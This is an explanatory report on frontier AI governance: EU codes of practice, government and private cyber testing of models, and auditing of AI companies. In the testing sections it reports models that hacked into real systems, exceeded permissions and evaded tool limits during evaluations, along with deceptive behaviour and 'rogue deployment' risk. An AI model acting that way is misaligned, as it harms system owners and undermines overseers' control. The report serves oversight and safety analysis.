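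About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and about half were small or new companies. The list has since grown to 95 signatories for the first section and 192 for the second, and some organisations signed both. The signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

Thousands of organisations publish AI-generated content, while the experts who drafted the safety chapter expected its rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, so we can't conclude that this code is nine times as successful as the other. Marking content is also fairly cheap, and the study of the White House pledges found that many companies already did it. Meta's choices fit this explanation, since it signed the code that asks for marks on content and refused the one that would have it justify to officials how dangerous its models are.

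### Are codes worth having?

Speed is a strong argument for codes. The Commission had a usable code for frontier models in 2025, but it still hasn't requested a harmonised standard for them. Companies can revise their own frameworks even faster. Anthropic says version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July, was the fifth version of 2026. The EU code will probably change more slowly, since its chairs recommended a review about every two years.

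Codes can also become the basis for laws. California, New York and the EU all built on companies' voluntary frameworks. Legislators could see that companies could test for dangerous abilities and tie safeguards to the results, so it was harder to dismiss such rules as unworkable. This may be the frameworks' most important effect, and it lasts even if the companies later weaken them.

The drawback of basing a law on existing practice is that it may require little that is new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft of the EU code with what leading companies had already promised or done. Where a measure matches a company's existing practice, signing the code changes nothing immediately, although it may make the practice harder to abandon.

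Still, the EU code requires more than companies tend to volunteer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* highlights the requirement for outside evaluators, which responds to the complaint that companies evaluate themselves. The code also covers more insider threats than Anthropic's own policy, which excludes sophisticated insiders. The code's definition includes senior researchers and spies who have infiltrated the company. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so this difference doesn't prove that it has broken the code, but it is an obvious thing for the AI Office to ask about.

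Critics also object to companies' influence over the text. Developers commented on each draft, and outsiders can't easily tell which clauses changed as a result. Some influence is unavoidable, because the companies know the most about how their models work. The EU's approach of putting independent experts in charge of drafting seems better than letting companies write the text themselves, as they do with their own frameworks.

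Vague wording is a problem in every kind of commitment. The White House pledge asked companies to "advance privacy" and "protect children", which almost any company could claim to do. The EU code is much more specific, but it still relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". How much this matters depends on who interprets them. If only the company does, it can easily justify doing very little. A regulator, however, can use vague terms to challenge a developer that has followed the code's literal wording but done a poor job.

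### What changes when a regulator can fine

The Commission's power to fine developers weakens two of the main objections to codes. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act, and so must a signatory that withdraws because its competitors are less careful.

Fines can also change the effect of competition. Suppose two developers have promised to delay their new models for a month to finish safety work, and each would earn an extra €200 million by releasing while the other waited. If the promise is voluntary, each has a strong reason to break it, especially if it expects the other to do the same. But if releasing early would breach the Act and bring a 50% chance of a €500 million fine, the expected fine of €250 million is more than the developer would earn by going first. Each can then be more confident that the other will wait. Anthropic said it lacked this kind of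 assurance when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The example depends on a fine being likely, and nothing so far suggests that it is. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had warned that the AI Office needed many more experts. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a safety unit of 100 people, almost three times the size of the evaluation unit in August 2026.

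The office can easily see when a developer's report is late, but without enough experts it will struggle to judge whether the developer was right to call a risk acceptable.

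## What can outside testing of a model establish?

An official who doubts that a risk is acceptable can ask someone other than the developer to test the model. Testing can produce evidence within days, but it is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two models in its title did so in every run they completed.

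### Who does the testing

AISI is a research organisation in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and works in much the same way. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Private evaluators, such as the security firm Irregular and the non-profit METR, also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

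The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's consent, and signatories of the EU code must usually bring in outside evaluators. California only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but attackers can download it as soon as outside testers can.

### Turning a danger into a task

A tester first has to decide which harm to worry about and which abilities a person or model would need to cause it. The tester then builds tasks as proxies for those abilities.

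The simplest hacking task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real attack takes many steps, though, and a model that does well on separate exercises may still fail to link those steps together. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute found public exercises too simple and unrealistic, so it moved from adapting them to building its own "cyber ranges", each a whole simulated network. One of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps.

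AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. A success there is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability, because the model has to find a way in that the designers didn't put there. But a failure would have shown less than in the earlier ranges, since nobody could be sure that a way in existed until a model found one.

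### Getting the model to do its best

According to Constantin, AISI ran its tests on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. AISI tested it without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. With those safeguards on, refusals might have hidden what the model could do.

Results also depend on the tools, instructions and computing power the tester provides. In its capture-the-flag tests, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks and up to 50 million for the harder ones. A tester that sets a lower limit might conclude that a model lacks a skill when the model has only run out of tokens.

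Chance also affects test results, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Two equally good versions would produce a gap of this size by chance more than one time in ten.

The Zero Energy results are much clearer:

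| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of model use | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which headlines focused on and which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

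Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to show that the model succeeds reliably in this setting. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on different tasks. In the test, which Irregular carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The agreement makes it less likely that the jump came from quirks in one test that happened to suit GPT-6 Astra.

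Testers can also learn from how a model succeeds, which a simple count of successes does not show. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

### What the network test supports

AISI disclosed several conditions that limit what anyone can conclude from the result:

| Condition | What the result supports | What remains unknown |
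|---|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without cyber safeguards | The models have the skill | Whether a member of the public could use it |
| The network had automated defences but no security team | The models can get past fixed defences | Whether people on watch would have noticed and stopped them |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details | The models can take over a network once they have a foothold | Whether they could get that foothold from outside |
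| The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users | The models can handle a network of this size | How they would do in a larger one, which has more ways in but is harder to navigate |

The setup error is the most important of these for the claim that the models "broke in", because they started roughly where an attacker would be after tricking an employee or finding a forgotten connection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of its range.

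Testing without safeguards is less of a flaw than it sounds, because safeguards wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights or was using an open-weight model with similar skills. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, reports that the NCSC, citing AISI, puts open models four to six months behind the best ones and expects them to have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. The news site The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones, so the date is uncertain, but the general expectation seems reasonable.

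The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice it. But at $168 per attempt, an attacker could try 100 companies for under $17,000 and needs only a few of them to be careless.

The last stage is to judge the risk from the score. OpenAI's rules define two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second definition well, but a test on one simulated network provides little evidence about the first.

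Officials need more than a correct rating to estimate how much harm to expect, because harm also depends on who gets the model and how well their victims defend themselves. When Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, judged that the latest models could quite possibly break into some British companies' networks, he relied partly on the level of security that the NCSC usually sees, which no test of a model can measure.

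### Why a clean result proves so little

One success in testing proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails every test might still succeed under other conditions or on the next attempt.

Suppose a tester sends 300 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards block every one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, a million dangerous requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

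If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The result also holds only for requests like those in the test, and attackers will try to find different ones. The trials may not be independent, because 300 rewordings of the same request are closer to one trial than to 300. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

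The same arithmetic applies to dangerous abilities. A model that fails 12 attempts in a row could still have a true success rate of 22%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

It's also hard to tell why a model failed a test. The Decoder points out that AISI's tests can't distinguish a model that lacks hacking skills from one that can't sustain a plan through a long attack. The difference matters because someone might be able to fix poor planning by improving the software that runs the model, without training a new one.

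OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its preliminary tests didn't prove that the model had reached the Critical level, but the company announced that it could not rule this out. A developer that waits for proof of danger will sometimes release a dangerous model because its tests were too weak. Taking precautions without proof costs money when the model turns out to be harmless, so competitors may be reluctant to do this.

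### Tests can cause harm themselves

Testers want to see what a model does with its safeguards off and with realistic tools, which is also when a tester's mistake can do the most damage.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real systems. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
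- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. The cases it described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

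Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the ones it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models ran without cyber safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

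Anthropic first found three such incidents, the ones that Representative Casar's office asked about. In August, staff gathering transcripts (records of test runs) for METR found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity. As the first search showed, a clean result applies only to the transcripts that were searched.

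Like Anthropic's models, models from Google, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI also had trouble in its own tests, and reported deceptive behaviour and harmful activity by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026).

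These accidents are a reason to isolate tests properly, but not to test less, because customers might have discovered the same behaviour if nobody had tested the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But isolation makes tests less realistic. A model without internet access can't misuse a real website, so testers can't learn how it would behave on one.

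### Do developers fix what testers find?

There is good evidence that testing leads developers to improve their safeguards before release. OpenAI used automated attacks to search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals, and then trained its models to resist them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also repeated earlier attacks to check that the fixes still worked.

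The company ran most of these tests itself, so they are better evidence for testing in general than for outside testing. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said that an attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of a session about half the time, and that it fixed them within one business day. The outside tester clearly succeeded, but customers were already using the product when it found the flaws.

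The effect of the Zero Energy test on OpenAI is harder to judge. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access, but it already suspected that its models had reached the Critical level, so it might have added these measures anyway. The results may be more useful to potential victims. The NCSC used them to urge organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier and to fix newly found flaws within hours.

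### Government and private testers compared

| | Government institutes | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements, sometimes covering unreleased models without safeguards | Contracts or other agreements with the developer |
| Secrecy | Can use classified information, and may hold back details that would help attackers | Often have to respect the developer's confidentiality terms |
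| Speed | Can test within days, but new ranges take months to build | Can also test quickly, and can specialise in one kind of danger |
| Independence | Don't need the developer's money, but answer to politicians | May need the developer's money and goodwill |

Governments have an advantage in knowledge. AISI could consult the NCSC, which sees attacks on British organisations that private firms may never hear about. AISI also published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so its work on Zero Energy was not secret.

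But the test had little time to influence the release. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI published its own safety document for the model four days later, and the public saw AISI's results two weeks after that. If AISI had found a problem that required new training, OpenAI would have had to choose between fixing it and keeping to its schedule.

AISI also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for longer than it did. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, so AISI can now use the range to detect greater capability in a later model only if that model solves it faster or more cheaply. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. Irregular's test has more room to measure improvement, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 38% of the challenges.

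Neither private firms nor government institutes are fully independent testers while developers can choose whether to give them access. A private firm that publishes an embarrassing result may lose a customer. A government institute might lose early access to the next model, and its government probably also wants AI companies to invest in the country. The best protection is to give several testers a legal right to test the same model, so that no developer can choose only the most lenient one.

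A test before release covers only the version and settings the developer provides. AISI's results can't show whether OpenAI keeps its safeguards on for every customer and contractor after release. To find that out, someone has to examine the company as well as the model.

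## Can outside auditors verify what AI companies say about safety?

Auditors can check things that testing a model can't reveal, such as who could use it, which safeguards were on and why managers approved its release. They can already catch mistakes and badly supported claims, but they can't yet rule out that a company is hiding something. For many safety claims, there is also no agreed standard for what counts as good enough.

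Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a plan for such audits, in which auditors would use information the public can't see. (Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that now do this kind of work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.)

### Why auditors need to see the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

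- The auditor examines the main product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.
- The company changes something after the audit. It might loosen a filter or let the model use a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
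- The public product is secure, but the systems that store the weights aren't.

The gap in the bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor chats is an example of the first problem.

Tests of a finished model also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in making this argument, since it now has staff inside OpenAI, but the break-in did begin in an internal test.

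An audit should cover a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Auditors can use records of chip use to find a training run that the company did not mention, or to learn that the company has lost track of its own activities. Interviews and decision records show who approves a release and what pressures they face, which helps auditors decide how far to trust the company's documents.

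METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early attempt to assess companies rather than single models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). Opportunity depends mostly on the company, so testing the model provides little evidence about it.

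### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. The cost figures are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents |
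| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff from across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and broken policies in the areas examined |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any model, system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major secret training runs |
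| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

Suppose a company says that its bioweapon filters are on for every user. At level 1, the auditor can attack the filters on the versions the company supplies, but has to trust the company's claim that every user gets those versions.

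At level 2, the auditor can look at logs. If 1% of all chats lack the filters and the auditor draws 500 chats at random, the chance of missing the problem is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. This holds only if the sample comes from all the chats. If the unfiltered chats are all contractors' chats, and the company stores those separately and provides only the logs of its public product, the auditor will find none of them even in a sample of 5 million.

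At level 3, an auditor can look at any system, and automatic monitoring should raise an alert when filters stop applying to a group of users. At level 4, the auditor also checks whether the chips did any work that is missing from the logs, which would make it hard for the company to secretly run a copy of the model without filters.

When the paper came out in January 2026, the best existing practice was at level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. In their summary, they describe levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, but in the main text they are slightly less definite about level 3, calling it at least "very difficult". They suggest both might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

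Money probably isn't the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $5 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue. The higher audit levels need technology that barely exists, such as trustworthy records of what every chip has computed. Until it is built, a company that lies consistently could pass even a good audit, though a careless one would likely fail.

### What auditors have found so far

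METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best evidence of what auditors can do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model.

METR (2026) found that this evidence didn't support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields.

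An argument with the right conclusion can still be worth criticising, because Anthropic will have to write the same kind of report about more capable models, and a weak method that led to the right answer in February could lead to a wrong one later. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

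METR had also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

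The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody outside the company could have pointed this out without seeing the private version.

Auditors can also check what a company removes from a public report. METR (2026) examined five redactions in a different Anthropic report in March. It judged that disclosing the passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than relying on the company's alone.

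So far, these reviews have visibly changed what Anthropic writes about its models, but it is much harder to tell whether they have changed which models the company trains or releases.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

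Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

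OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later, with narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and their terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
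| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
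| What the company can ask to remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

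All three have the right to tell the public when redactions have affected their work, which makes it harder for a company to remove an important finding without anyone knowing.

METR will also look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. This work may be very useful, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

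Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's safety programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

The difference matters because an auditor often doesn't know in advance where the problem is. METR's team at Anthropic can ask colleagues about something odd and follow it up. Someone assigned to review alignment tests has no obvious reason to look at contractors' logs.

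The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of OpenAI's terms. Outsiders know least about these models, which may be the company's most capable. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. But the public won't learn of a problem with an internal model unless the committee or the company chooses to disclose it.

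Anthropic's terms are clearly better, but they are still voluntary. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a fair objection to the comparison, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But a reviewer who can be dismissed may still find things out, and METR's reviews have already slightly embarrassed Anthropic.

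### What the new laws require

A law can take away the company's choice about whether to let auditors in. Three states passed measures on AI auditing in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. (The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with some of the bills.)

Illinois went furthest. Alongside its yearly outside audit, SB 315 sets rules for the auditor's access, the keeping of results and their publication.

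California's two laws are about the auditors. SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, private auditors that a government licenses or recognises. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. (Another California bill, AB 1, is still a proposal.)

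Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license such auditors. If the study goes as planned, the legislature could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois requires audits but needs competent auditors to do them. California is setting up a system for recognising auditors but does not, in these two laws, require developers to hire one. Illinois could use California's standards once they exist.

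The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted report after each yearly audit and send it to federal officials and to any state attorney general who opted in, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

A licensed verification organization would judge a very large developer's safeguards and could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. This would address one of the main problems with private audits, that a report has no effect unless someone acts on it.

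However, these organizations would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is extremely difficult. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 100, because the expected loss is $100 billion. No existing method can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a new kind of disaster, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. The test also ignores how the benefits and risks are distributed among people.

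Federal officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and they could make the question more manageable, for example by listing the safeguards an auditor should expect to find. The bill would also limit states' audit rules, so weak federal rules could leave the country with less auditing than it would have without the bill.

### Keeping auditors independent

The most common objection to private auditing is that the audited company pays, which gives auditors the same reason to be lenient that private testers have. The FRONTIER Act would largely leave this problem in place, since the developer would hire its own verification organization. The bill addresses the problem mainly through a yearly report to Congress on whether these organizations are independent of the industry.

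Pooled fees and assigned auditors are often confused as remedies. Under pooled fees, all developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Under assignment, a public body decides who audits whom. Assignment is probably more important. If developers can still choose their auditors, pooling the fees won't stop auditors from competing to please them. An assigned auditor gains little by pleasing the company, even if the company pays for the audit.

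Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3, and several independently selected teams to conduct them at level 4. For lower levels they propose milder rules, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors.

Social ties and the need for a company's cooperation can make an auditor less independent, as money can. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and the use of equipment and office space, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to do the follow-up it hopes for in 2027. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to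 step aside. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence that the ties haven't made it timid, but a stricter rule on such ties would be sensible once there are enough other auditors.

There are currently too few qualified auditors. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the field is small. An audit can require experts in hacking, biology, machine learning and corporate governance, and few organisations have them all. Stricter independence rules would make the shortage worse, because the people who understand frontier models best have often just left a developer.

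Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of the work and take responsibility for the result. The FRONTIER Act would allow this. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

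A supervisor would help with several of these problems. It could assign auditors, investigate complaints and repeat a sample of audits to check whether the first auditor missed something. But it would have to recruit its own experts from the same small group. Legislators should therefore be careful about requiring too many audits too soon, since a superficial audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions.

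### What counts as passing?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more fundamental objection that talk of verifying and auditing is premature given the state of the science. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Even a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test.

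Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risks, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy what works. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from rapid AI development, could join the debate over standards, and anyone could judge whether the investigators had done a good job.

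This is convincing for claims about loss of control, but much less so for other claims. An auditor can already check whether the filters are on for every user, whether anyone outside a small team can copy the weights, and whether staff responded to alerts within the time the company's rules allow. For example, an auditor with OpenAI's alert records could work out how often staff meet the company's 30-minute limit for top-priority alerts.

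As with standards, it makes much more sense to start with claims like these than to ask an auditor to certify that a frontier model is safe. Cotra wants the evidence published, and the public can judge an audit contract by whether it allows this. If the auditor can publish a verdict but must leave out most of the evidence, everyone else has to take the verdict on trust.

### Stale findings and leaked secrets

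Audits take time, and AI companies change quickly. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. Four days after the review came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The yearly audits that Illinois requires could be out of date for most of the year.

Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how fast each thing changes:

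- Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year.
- A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.
- Software would continuously watch the things that can change overnight, such as filters and the tools a model can use.

Auditors would also list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. If an auditor had approved a model on the condition that a certain filter was on, switching off the filter would cancel the approval. Listing the conditions is worthwhile even for simple audits, since it takes almost no effort. Continuous monitoring is harder, because the auditor has to trust the monitoring software and someone has to respond to its alerts.

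Developers also worry, with some reason, that auditors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

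To limit the damage a leak could do, METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see what an unreleased model writes, and its staff refer to such models by code names like "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). An auditor can also work on the company's premises and devices, so that confidential information stays on site. Companies use similar arrangements when they inspect each other's books before a merger. An auditor who works inside two rival companies could also carry ideas from one to the other, and the usual solution is to use separate teams.

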